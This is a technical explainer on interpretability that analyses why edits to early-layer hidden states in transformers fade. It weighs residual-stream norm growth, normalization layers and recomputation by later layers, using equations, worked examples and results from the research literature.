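# Why edits to a transformer's early layers fade: residual-stream norm growth, normalization and recomputation

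## What a hidden-state edit is and what it means for one to fade

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the vector that one layer passes to the next is called the hidden state. A hidden-state edit is a deliberate change to that vector before the remaining layers run. Researchers make these edits to change what a model does without retraining it, and to test whether it uses a particular concept. For example, if a classifier mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, a user can shift its hidden state toward the states it produces for fierce, muscular animals and see whether the label changes.

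Editing an early layer of a deep language model often leaves the output roughly unchanged. People usually explain this in one of three ways. The first is that the hidden state's norm grows with depth, so the edit becomes a smaller share of it. The second is that normalization layers rescale what later layers read. The third is that later layers recompute the concept from information the edit didn't change. To weigh these explanations, we need to define fairly exactly what an edit is and which quantity must shrink for it to count as faded.

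### The residual stream

A transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel.

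Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, by reading the streams at other positions and writing a mixture of what it finds there into the present one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. GPT-3, with 96 layers, therefore makes 192 additions at each position. If $k$ counts the sublayers, one equation covers them all:

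$$h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(\mathrm{Norm}(h_k))$$

Here $h_k$ is the residual stream just before sublayer $k$, $F_k$ is the attention or MLP computation, and Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. The output of $F_k$ is the sublayer write, $w_k$. After the last sublayer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies the result by a matrix to score every possible next token.

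In this design, called pre-norm, normalization acts only on the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads and leaves the stream itself unchanged. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in this form. The older post-norm design normalizes the stream itself after every addition, so much of what follows does not apply to it.

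Elhage and colleagues noted that because layers only add to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. An early edit should therefore reach the end of the network by default, which makes fading look odd at first. However, they did see hints of deletion, as some attention heads and MLP neurons seem to read a piece of information and write its negative.

### From a desired concept value to an edit

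The coordinates of the residual stream aren't labelled with concepts, so a researcher who wants to edit a concept must first find out how the network encodes it. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a concept's value from a hidden state. To train one, a researcher collects hidden states from many inputs and pairs each with the correct label for its input ("fierce" or "not fierce"). A linear probe consists of a direction $p$ and an offset $b$, and its reading is $q(h) = p \cdot h + b$. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A probe can predict a concept accurately from information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

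Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the probe into a general way of editing. They started from concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of human concepts first and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. A user of such a model can overwrite a wrong concept and get a new answer. Laguna and colleagues wanted the same for ordinary networks that nobody had built that way, with a doctor correcting a chest X-ray classifier as the motivating case. Their procedure has three steps:

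1. Train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts $c$ from the hidden state $z$ at one chosen layer.
2. Given the desired concept values $c'$, look for a hidden state $z'$ close to $z$ from which the probe reads $c'$.
3. Run the remaining layers on $z'$ and take the new output.

Ideally $z'$ would be the nearest state at which the reading is exactly $c'$. In practice they minimize a softer objective,

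$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^c(q(z'), c') + d(z, z'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^c$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired values, $d$ is a distance (Euclidean in the main experiments), and $\lambda$ sets how much the reading matters against staying close.

For a single concept and a linear probe, the exact version has a closed-form solution. Moving at right angles to $p$ adds distance without changing the probe's reading, so the edit must lie along $p$. Its size depends on the gap between the current reading $q(z)$ and the desired reading $c'$: $\delta = (c' - q(z))\,p/\|p\|^2$. The edit is therefore larger for inputs whose current reading is further from the desired one.

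Larger values of $\lambda$ made edits more effective but also produced more unnatural states. On synthetic data, edited states mostly stayed among the natural ones at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many landed outside them at 0.4. The main experiments used 0.8, so at least some of those edits probably put the network in states it would never reach on its own.

To score the procedure, Laguna and colleagues defined intervenability, the average fall in the network's prediction error when a user makes the edit:

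$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}^y(f(x), y) - \mathcal{L}^y(g(z'), y)\right]$$

The first term is the error of the whole network $f$ on input $x$ with true answer $y$. The second is the error when the later layers $g$ run on the edited state. A positive score means supplying correct concept values improves the answers. Untuned networks scored positively on synthetic data and animal photographs but not on two chest X-ray datasets, where the edits became useful only after the researchers fine-tuned the layers above the edit to respond to them. The researchers suggest this is because the X-ray networks did not rely much on those concepts.

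In the X-ray and animal classifiers, the edited layer was fixed in advance, and only two fully connected layers came after it. Applying the same procedure near the bottom of a language model leaves dozens of sublayers after the edit.

Probe edits of this kind predate 2024. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues moved hidden states step by step along the gradient of a probe's loss in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022), for instance to give a simulated car the information that another car was nearby.

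Two other forms of edit are common in language models. One, usually called activation steering, adds a fixed vector, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, compute $v$ as the mean hidden state over texts that show a concept minus the mean over texts that do not. The other removes a concept by projecting out its unit direction $u$, $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$, so that a linear probe along $u$ can no longer detect the concept. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists INLP, Amnesic Probing and LEACE as methods that remove linearly represented information. All these edits add a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at a chosen layer and chosen positions, but they differ in whether $\delta$ depends on the input.

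### Four meanings of fading

Let $\tilde h_k$ be the stream in the edited run and $\Delta_k = \tilde h_k - h_k$ its difference from the unedited run. In the plainest sense, an edit fades when the absolute difference $\|\Delta_k\|$ shrinks with depth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured this quantity for small perturbations around a single token. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network, and fell only in the last layers.

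Absolute sizes are hard to compare across depth, though, because the stream itself gets longer. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, ran into this while studying pruning, the removal of weights to make a model cheaper, and switched to relative size:

$$\frac{\|\tilde h_k - h_k\|}{\|h_k\|}$$

They report it together with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two streams. Absolute and relative size can move in opposite directions. In GPT2-XL the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, according to the post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. Suppose the difference made by an edit grows by only 2% per layer. After 40 layers the difference has more than doubled in absolute size but dropped to 38% of its original relative size, so whether the edit has faded depends on which measure is used.

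Neither number involves the concept. In a third sense, an edit fades when the concept reading returns to its old value. The clearest example is in *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026), a study of diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. The concept was progress, the fraction of tokens already filled in, and the researchers trained a separate probe for it at every layer. In a model called LLaDA, they edited layer 6 of 32 so that the stream looked like that of a different stage. The readings drifted back layer by layer until, in the final blocks, they were almost the same as without the edit. Only extreme targets, such as "completely finished", left a lasting gap. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a similar result for a direction instead of a probe. An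 early intervention turned one narrow component of the stream by more than 90 degrees, but by the second-to-last layer the component was within about two degrees of its original orientation in all seven ordinary dense models.

A probe's reading can return to its original value even though the edit still affects the residual stream. Suppose the reading was −1 and an edit added 2 along the probe's direction, raising it to +1. In response, later sublayers add −2 along that direction and 3 along another. The reading is −1 again, but the edited and unedited streams are now 3 apart, compared with 2 right after the edit. The reading can also return because probes at different layers read different directions. If the network moves a concept from one direction to another in deeper layers, the later probe will not detect an edit that has stayed exactly where it was.

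In the fourth sense, the one most people care about, an edit has faded when the model's output is the same as it would be without the edit. Rulli and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the edit. Edits in shallow layers changed the predictions about as much as random vectors of the same length did. At layer 29, the concept edit had about twice the effect of a random vector of equal length, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). So even at a fixed layer and size, an edit's direction matters a good deal, and a small difference in the hidden state can change the output more than a larger difference in another direction.

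An edit can easily change what a probe reads from a hidden state without changing the network's output. Tucker and colleagues describe a network that stores "animal or vehicle" identically in two neurons. If the probe relies on one neuron and the later layers rely on the other, an edit through the probe will change the probe's reading but not the network's behaviour. They addressed this by hiding random parts of the hidden state from the probe during training, so that it had to learn every copy. In an image classifier with about 51% accuracy, supplying the animal-or-vehicle answer through an ordinary probe raised accuracy to 53%, and supplying it through the modified probe raised accuracy to 54%. The gain is modest but in the direction that the two-neuron example predicts.

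An unchanged output may not indicate a problem. Laguna and colleagues note that a network's output need not respond to a concept that does not help predict the answer, and that supplying the true concept values gains little when the hidden states already match them. One should check that the same edit works at some later layer before asking why it faded.

Conversely, an edit can change the output as intended without changing the intended internal state, at least at the point of the edit. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Changing a 16-dimensional part of the stream at layer 12 made the model apply the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, against about 2% for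 random edits of the same kind. An ordinary steering vector gave the desired next state in 64% of held-out cases under the first set of rules. At most 13.4% of that vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the 16 dimensions that held the state, so it mostly changed other parts of the stream, even though its outputs looked like those of a weaker version of the first edit. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers converted the vector into the right state.

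### The difference identity

All four measurements depend on $\Delta_k$, and in a pre-norm transformer one can say exactly what it consists of. Suppose someone adds $\delta$ just before sublayer $\ell$. Without the edit, the stream at any later point is the stream at $\ell$ plus everything written since:

$$h_k = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{k-1} w_j$$

With the edit, the starting point shifts by $\delta$ and the later sublayers read a different stream, so they write $\tilde w_j$ in place of $w_j$:

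$$\tilde h_k = h_\ell + \delta + \sum_{j=\ell}^{k-1} \tilde w_j$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$\Delta_k = \delta + \sum_{j=\ell}^{k-1} (\tilde w_j - w_j)$$

The difference at layer $k$ is the original edit $\delta$ plus the sum of the changes in all later writes. This is exact for edits of any size and holds at each position separately. At unedited positions, $\delta$ is zero, so the whole difference comes from changed writes, which began when attention sublayers read from an edited position.

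The identity is exact but has limited predictive value. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, the stream is a plain sum, but each term after the edit is a nonlinear function of everything before it, so the late difference is neither $\delta$ nor any simple function of $\delta$. For early edits, the changes in later writes can be large. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's write changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later writes far more than skipping one in the second half. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and a handful of maths problems, so the typical change is smaller, but it still isn't safe to assume that an early $\delta$ leaves later writes unchanged.

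Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the same expansion to show what happens when an edit is very large. When one adds $\alpha v$ at every position, the changed writes stay bounded however large $\alpha$ gets, because each sublayer reads a normalized stream, while $\alpha v$ itself grows without bound. A strong enough edit at any layer therefore reaches the output, but at that strength the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. Fading is therefore a concern only for edits of moderate size, which are the only ones of much use.

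In these terms, the three explanations are claims about different quantities. Dilution means that $\delta$ survives intact while $\|h_k\|$ grows, so the edit makes up a shrinking share of the stream. Normalization means that a difference of fixed size changes a sublayer's normalized input less when the stream's norm is larger. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this for a single step but leaves open whether the difference grows or shrinks over many layers. Recomputation means that later sublayers write the concept's original value again, using information that the edit left unchanged. If they write exactly the same thing in the edited and unedited runs, the writes cancel in the subtraction and $\Delta_k$ does not change, so only a write that changes in response to the edit can remove any of $\delta$.

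## How the growing residual stream shrinks an edit's share

Dilution is the simplest of the three explanations for fading, because it doesn't require the edit itself to change. How much dilution matters depends on how fast the stream grows and on the edit's initial size.

### How fast the stream grows

Two researchers measured the 4.5% growth rate for GPT2-XL by running dozens of ordinary-looking prompts through the model and recording the stream's norm at every layer and token position. The rate was nearly constant between layers 5 and 41 of the model's 48, so the norm grew roughly 4.9-fold over that stretch. Most of the other open models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, and in GPT-2 small the growth was faster than exponential. *SiameseNorm* (2026), which proposes a new normalization scheme, also reports near-exponential growth in a pre-norm model.

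Exponential growth seems odd at first, because each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so the size of its write shouldn't depend on the stream's norm. Suppose the embedding and every write had norm 1. If each write were at right angles to the stream, the squared norm would rise by 1 each time, and after $l$ writes the norm would be $\sqrt{1+l}$. If each write pointed the same way as the stream, the norm would grow linearly, to $1+l$. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that some growth is close to inevitable, since successive writes are unlikely to keep pointing against the stream in such a high-dimensional space. But exponential growth requires the writes themselves to get larger with depth.

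This could happen because the later layers have larger weights, or because the normalized copy still carries some property, such as the number of features present, that rises with depth and makes the writes bigger. Tests on GPT2-XL mostly favour larger weights. In attention, the matrices that turn what each of a layer's 25 heads reads into what it writes grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed the same kind of random vector into every layer's MLP, the outputs still grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43, at the same rate as the real outputs, so the growth there doesn't depend on anything special in the stream.

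The MLP evidence is less clear than the attention evidence. Random inputs produced much larger outputs than real inputs did, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate. The fraction of active neurons grew exponentially, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20.

This does not explain why training would produce such weights. The researchers' favoured guess, which they did not test directly, is that overwriting is easier than deleting. To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a sublayer must write $-v$ at the right length, but normalization has removed the information about how long the stream is. Writing new content 4.5% larger than the previous layer's doesn't require that information, and it still reduces the old content's influence. If they are right, dilution helps the network clear out stale information.

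The norm doesn't always keep growing. At the first token position and at padding positions, it rises sharply in the early layers and falls near the end. The first token can attend only to itself, so its stream barely varies between prompts and a later layer can learn the exact vector to subtract. That fits the guess well. The guess is harder to reconcile with some models from the research group EleutherAI, in which the norm falls at ordinary positions too. Perhaps those models predict the stream's length well enough to delete some content, but nobody has checked.

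### Growing streams and weaker writes

For the stream to grow by a constant factor, the writes must grow in proportion to it. Csordás and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and found that the stream grew quickly while the writes grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the writes stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle (most of all in the attention sublayers), and recovered only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 have the same pattern. The Qwen 3 models follow it less closely. Their later layers' contributions decline less, especially in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the early layers matter less than the late ones.

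Part of the reason is probably weight decay, a standard training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. A sublayer's input has a fixed size, so the sublayer can write more only if it has larger weights, which the penalty discourages. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives causal evidence that weight decay limits the scale of the stream. The researchers took a small model partway through training and continued the run with and without the penalty. The typical coordinate at the position they tracked kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate.

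Figliolia and Millidge describe a second obstacle, which is that the residual stream's length varies across token positions. Normalization removes this length from the sublayer's input, so the sublayer can match its write to the average length but not to the length at a given token. The same write may change the direction of a short stream a lot and barely affect a long one.

Weak writes by late layers help an early edit keep its share of the residual stream, because a layer cannot lengthen the stream by more than the length of what it adds. If a late layer adds a vector 3% as long as the stream, the stream grows by at most 3%, and the early edit loses at most about 3% of its remaining share.

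Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each write and the residual stream it is added to. A positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens something already present, a negative one that it erases something, and one near zero that it adds something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It switched to positive at the middle, where the relative size of the writes drops.

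So the network does seem to erase part of its stream even as the stream grows. Both can happen because a write can partly oppose the stream and still lengthen it. For example, if a write is half as long as the stream and has a cosine of −0.2 with it, the squared norm goes from 1 to $1 - 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05$, which makes the stream about 2.5% longer.

Erasure matters here because the dilution argument requires the edit to survive intact. A sublayer that erases a fixed proportion of whatever it reads along some direction will also erase part of an edit along that direction, but one that writes the same erasing vector with or without the edit leaves the edit untouched. The cosine doesn't distinguish these cases. Csordás and colleagues also note that models may store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the cosine's sign harder to interpret, and that when a layer erases old content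 and adds new content in one write, the new content doesn't show up in the cosine.

### The share of an intact edit

Suppose that no later sublayer changes its write in response to the edit. The difference identity then reduces to $\Delta_k = \delta$ at every later layer, and the edit's relative size $r_k$ falls only because $\|h_k\|$ grows. If the stream grows by a factor $g$ per layer, then

$$r_k = r_\ell \, g^{-(k-\ell)}$$

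where $\ell$ and $k$ now count layers. Take an edit of norm 20 on a stream of norm 100, a share of 20%. After 30 layers at $g = 1.045$ the stream's norm is about 375 and the edit's share is 5.3%. The share halves every $\ln 2/\ln 1.045$ layers, or about every 16. Relative size is the thing to track because sublayers read a normalized copy of the stream.

The same arithmetic applies to anything written early, including the model's own writes. The researcher TurnTrout gives an example: if the stream's norm grows 5% per layer, an MLP output of norm 5 added to a stream of norm 100 falls from 5% of the stream's norm to about 1.2% after 30 layers.

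How quickly an edit loses share depends on the shape of the growth curve as well as its speed. If the norm grows exponentially, an edit loses share at the same rate wherever it is made. If the norm grows as $\sqrt{1+l}$, as it does when writes are equal in size and perpendicular, the earliest edits lose share fastest, because doubling the norm takes four times as many terms in the sum. An edit made after 10 writes would lose half its share by the 43rd write, while one made after 40 writes would take until the 163rd.

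Dilution cannot bring back the value that an edit replaced, though, because it shrinks the model's own early evidence by the same factor as the edit. Suppose the early layers put −10 along a concept's direction in a stream of norm 100, and an edit adds 20 to make it +10. Thirty layers later, if nothing else writes to that direction, the concept makes up −2.7% of the unedited stream and +2.7% of the edited one. Both values are weaker, but the edited one still has the opposite sign from the original.

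For a probe to read the old sign again, some later layer has to write the old value again, and dilution makes this easier. Suppose an edit changes the concept's value from −10 to +10, and later layers then add −28 in both runs, which keeps the concept at about a tenth of the unedited stream. The unedited total is −38 and the edited total is −18. The edit's full +20 is still present, but the probe reads the old sign.

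### Fixed and relative edit sizes

Whether norm growth makes early edits weaker than late ones, as people often assume, depends on how one chooses the size of the edit. If an edit $\delta$ passes through the network unchanged, its share at the last layer $L$ is $\|\delta\|/\|h_L\|$, which is the same for a given edit size whichever layer is edited.

The table uses an example stream whose norm is 100 at layer 5 and grows by 4.5% per layer up to layer 41. It compares edits with a fixed norm of 20 to edits whose norm is 20% of the stream's norm at the layer where they are made.

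| Layer of the edit | Stream norm there | Fixed edit: norm | Fixed edit: share at layer 41 | Relative edit: norm | Relative edit: share at layer 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 4.1% | 20 | 4.1% |
| 23 | 221 | 20 | 4.1% | 44 | 9.1% |
| 41 | 488 | 20 | 4.1% | 98 | 20% |

An edit of fixed size ends with a 4.1% share whichever layer it is made at. If anything, an early edit has an advantage, because it affects more layers. By layer 23, an edit made at layer 5 has the same share as a new edit of the same size, and it has already been part of the input to the 18 layers in between, at shares between 20% and 9%. So dilution does not explain why an edit of norm 20 would work at layer 23 if the same vector fails at layer 5.

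When each edit is sized relative to the residual stream at its layer, the early edit ends up with about a fifth of the late edit's share, entirely because it was smaller in absolute terms.

Most edits are probably relative to the stream's length, even when nobody chose to make them so. The length of a steering vector built from the difference between two mean hidden states depends on the layer where the researcher measured them. If that difference stays a constant proportion of the stream's length, a vector from layer 5 will be about a fifth as long as one from layer 41. Probe edits behave similarly because they move the stream only far enough to change the probe's reading at that layer. How closely the length of an edit tracks the length of the stream presumably varies by concept. Where the two grow together, norm growth puts early edits at a disadvantage, and a researcher can test for this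 by making the early edit longer.

### How far back later layers depend on earlier writes

If the residual stream's growth made the outputs of much earlier layers negligible, removing them from the stream would do little harm. TurnTrout proposed testing this by giving each layer only the outputs of the last $k$ layers. The smallest $k$ that leaves behaviour essentially unchanged is the model's effective layer horizon.

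When Joseph Miller ran the experiment, GPT-2 small seemed too small to have such a horizon. In GPT2-XL, the loss (the model's average prediction error) started near 9 at the shortest horizons and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.1418 as the horizon grew, with the sharpest fall between 10 and 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, a write keeps 64% of its original share after 10 layers and 33% after 25. So, roughly as dilution predicts, cutting off writes that had lost about a third of their share raised the loss substantially, while cutting off only those that had lost two thirds or more raised it much less.

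The curve would flatten somewhat even without dilution. A horizon of 25 has no effect on the first 25 layers, because they have no older outputs to lose. Lengthening the horizon further can help only the layers after that, and there are fewer of them at each step. TurnTrout suggests enforcing horizons of up to 20 only from layer 20 onwards, so that every affected layer loses something, but this leaves the earlier layers untested. GPT2-XL was not trained on truncated streams, so at short horizons some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

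A model trained with a short horizon from the start avoids that problem. Moonshot's Kimi Team trained one for *Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper about replacing the ordinary residual sum. The model had 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers, and each read a learned mixture of the embedding and the last eight sublayer outputs. Its loss was 1.764, against 1.766 for an ordinary residual stream and 1.737 for a version that could draw on every earlier output. The model did no worse than the ordinary one without direct access to older writes, although the learned mixture may have partly compensated for losing them. The better result with full access suggests that old writes still contain useful information that an ordinary stream makes hard to use.

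An early edit can still affect the output even if its horizon is short. The layers just after the edit can read it and write what they compute from it back into the residual stream, and these writes are larger and more recent than the edit. Dilution weakens the edit's direct effect on much later layers.

### When a few coordinates hold most of the length

At some positions, a few coordinates account for most of the stream's length, although the calculations so far have treated all its content as contributing evenly. Researchers call the values at these coordinates massive activations, and they can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude.

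*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these huge values to their source in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers add them at a few tokens, they persist through the middle of the network, and one or a few late sublayers cancel them by writing values of the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the 14th of 72 sublayers adds them and the 70th and 72nd remove them. This pattern matches the rise and fall of the norm at GPT2-XL's first position. It also shows that a network can precisely delete predictable content, such as these values, which are nearly constant from one input to the next.

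Dilution can therefore be temporary. If an edit has norm 20 in a stream of norm 100, and a sublayer then adds 2,000 in a single unrelated coordinate, the edit's share drops from 20% to 1%. If a late sublayer cancels that spike and nothing else has changed, the share returns to 20%. An edit at such a token could have little effect on the middle sublayers and still be present at the end.

Large coordinates also make the total norm a misleading measure of an edit's relative size. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* points out that massive activations can dominate the norm even though they hardly vary between inputs. An edit equal to 1% of the norm may therefore be large compared with the differences between texts. Comparing the edit with both the norm and those differences would give a better idea of its size.

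The norm is more concentrated in some models than in others. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest coordinate at a token, the overall size of the stream there changed by only about 5%. The small models they trained from scratch had many large coordinates of graded sizes, while EleutherAI's fully trained Pythia models had a few that were far larger than the rest.

### Designs that remove norm growth

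Several teams have tried to stop the growth, mainly because it wastes late layers. *Attention Residuals* calls the problem "PreNorm dilution": each layer's output counts for less as the stream's norm grows, so deeper layers must learn ever larger outputs to have any influence. An early edit, by contrast, keeps more of its share when late layers add little to the stream.

*LayerRoPE* (2026), a paper on encoding depth in transformers, sorts earlier remedies into those that scale what enters or leaves the stream and those that rebuild the residual path. LayerNorm Scaling, one of the scaling methods, multiplies each layer's normalized input by a factor that shrinks as one over the square root of depth. Smaller inputs generally produce smaller writes, so the stream should grow more slowly and early content should keep more of its share.

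Attention Residuals rebuilds the path. In place of a running total, each sublayer $l$ reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights that add up to 1:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$. Each weight comes from comparing a learned vector for sublayer $l$ with a normalized copy of $v_i$, so an output doesn't get more weight just for being long. Block Attention Residuals reduces the computing resources needed by grouping the sublayers into about eight blocks. Within a block the outputs add up as usual, and the weighted average runs over the block totals. In a 48-billion-parameter model, output sizes rose within each block and then reset at the boundary, while with ordinary residual connections they kept rising with depth. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports that its gated design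 limits output sizes about as well as full Attention Residuals.

In an ordinary transformer, adding $\delta$ to the stream at layer 5 adds it to everything that later layers read. Full Attention Residuals have no such stream, so adding $\delta$ to the mixture that layer 5 reads affects later layers only through what layer 5 and its successors compute from it. A lasting edit has to change one of the stored outputs, which each later sublayer then reads with its own weight. In a 16-layer model that the Kimi Team examined, most sublayers put the greatest weight on the output just before them, but the embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few layers drew on much earlier outputs. An early edit might therefore reach one late layer at nearly full strength and miss the layers next to it.

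Block Attention Residuals may also weaken very early edits. *DepthBench* (2026), a study of how residual designs use depth, trained models of 16 to 32 layers and found that, until the first block is complete, the sublayers give almost no weight to the running sum and in effect keep taking the embedding as their input. An edit to the running sum at that point would barely affect the next few layers, even though the norm has hardly grown. It could affect later layers once the block total is available as a source.

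Large models now use these designs too. Kimi (2026) states that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model with the block version. Growth rates from GPT2-XL or Llama are little help in predicting what would happen to an edit in either model.

The design in Figliolia and Millidge makes it easiest to separate dilution from norm growth. Their network keeps the stream at a fixed length and stores the accumulated norm as a separate number. It removes the part of each sublayer's output that is parallel to the stream, so that the output only turns the stream, and sets the output's size relative to the stream's. After adding the output, the network rescales the stream to its original length. In one comparison, the norm was about 120 times lower than in an ordinary transformer.

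An edit still loses share in this network, because the rescaling that holds the norm constant shrinks everything already in the stream. If a write is $a$ times as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the old content shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a^2}$. At the start of training, ignoring a gate that can reduce the writes, $a$ is $1/\sqrt{l}$ at layer $l$. An edit with a 20% share just before layer 5 would then fall to 7.4% after layer 36, the same as in an ordinary stream with equal, perpendicular writes. An early edit will fade as long as later layers keep adding new content of a similar relative size.

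## What normalization layers do to an edit

Each sublayer in a pre-norm transformer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. An edit keeps its original size in the stream, but it gets smaller in the normalized copy as the stream's norm grows.

### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and their derivative

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to shorten training. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it subtracts the coordinates' mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

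$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain $g$ and the offset $b$ in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and left it out. Their RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, only divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

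$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ by its root mean square, then multiplies each component by a gain. With the gain set to 1, it keeps the direction of the vector and sets its length to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of components. Doubling $x$ doubles its root mean square, so the output stays the same. In tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

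To see what this does to a small edit, write $\hat x = x/\|x\|$ for the unit vector along the stream. Adding $\delta$ changes the stream's length by about $\hat x \cdot \delta$, which is the part of the edit that points along the stream. So

$$\sqrt d\,\frac{x+\delta}{\|x+\delta\|} \approx \sqrt d\,\frac{x+\delta}{\|x\| + \hat x\cdot\delta} \approx \sqrt d\,\hat x + \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(\delta - (\hat x\cdot\delta)\,\hat x\right)$$

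The last term is the change in the output. The matrix that produces it from $\delta$ is called the Jacobian:

$$J = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(I - \hat x\hat x^\top\right)$$

The fraction divides the edit by the stream's current length, and the bracket removes any part of the edit along the stream's own direction. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same form for the centred vector, and it also removes any part of the edit that adds the same amount to every coordinate. The learned gain then rescales each coordinate, so it can partly offset the division for some edits and shrink others further.

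The removal is not quite complete, because implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* derives that the fraction surviving along $\hat x$, relative to other directions, is $d\varepsilon/(\|x\|^2 + d\varepsilon)$. With 4,096 coordinates, a stream of length 100 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that is about four millionths.

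Normalization removes little of a random edit when it removes the part that lies along the residual stream, because with 4,096 coordinates only about 1/64 of the edit's length typically lies along any one direction. A steering vector isn't random and could overlap with the stream much more.

### A three-dimensional example

The table shows RMSNorm, with a gain of 1, applied to a stream with three coordinates. Without an edit, the sublayer's input is $(\sqrt 3, 0, 0) \approx (1.732, 0, 0)$ in every row.

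| Stream $x$ | Edit $\delta$ | Copy the sublayer reads | Actual change | Change predicted by the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1.723, 0.172, 0) | (−0.009, 0.172, 0) | (0, 0.173, 0) |
| (40, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1.732, 0.043, 0) | (−0.001, 0.043, 0) | (0, 0.043, 0) |
| (10, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1.732, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (10, 0, 0) | (0, 10, 0) | (1.225, 1.225, 0) | (−0.507, 1.225, 0) | (0, 1.732, 0) |

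When the stream is four times as long, the same edit $(0,1,0)$ changes the copy by a quarter as much.

The edit $(1,0,0)$ lengthens the stream without changing its direction, so the sublayer receives the same input as it would without the edit. This is true of any edit along the stream's direction unless it is strong enough to reverse the stream. For example, $(-20,0,0)$ would flip the normalized copy to $(-1.732, 0, 0)$.

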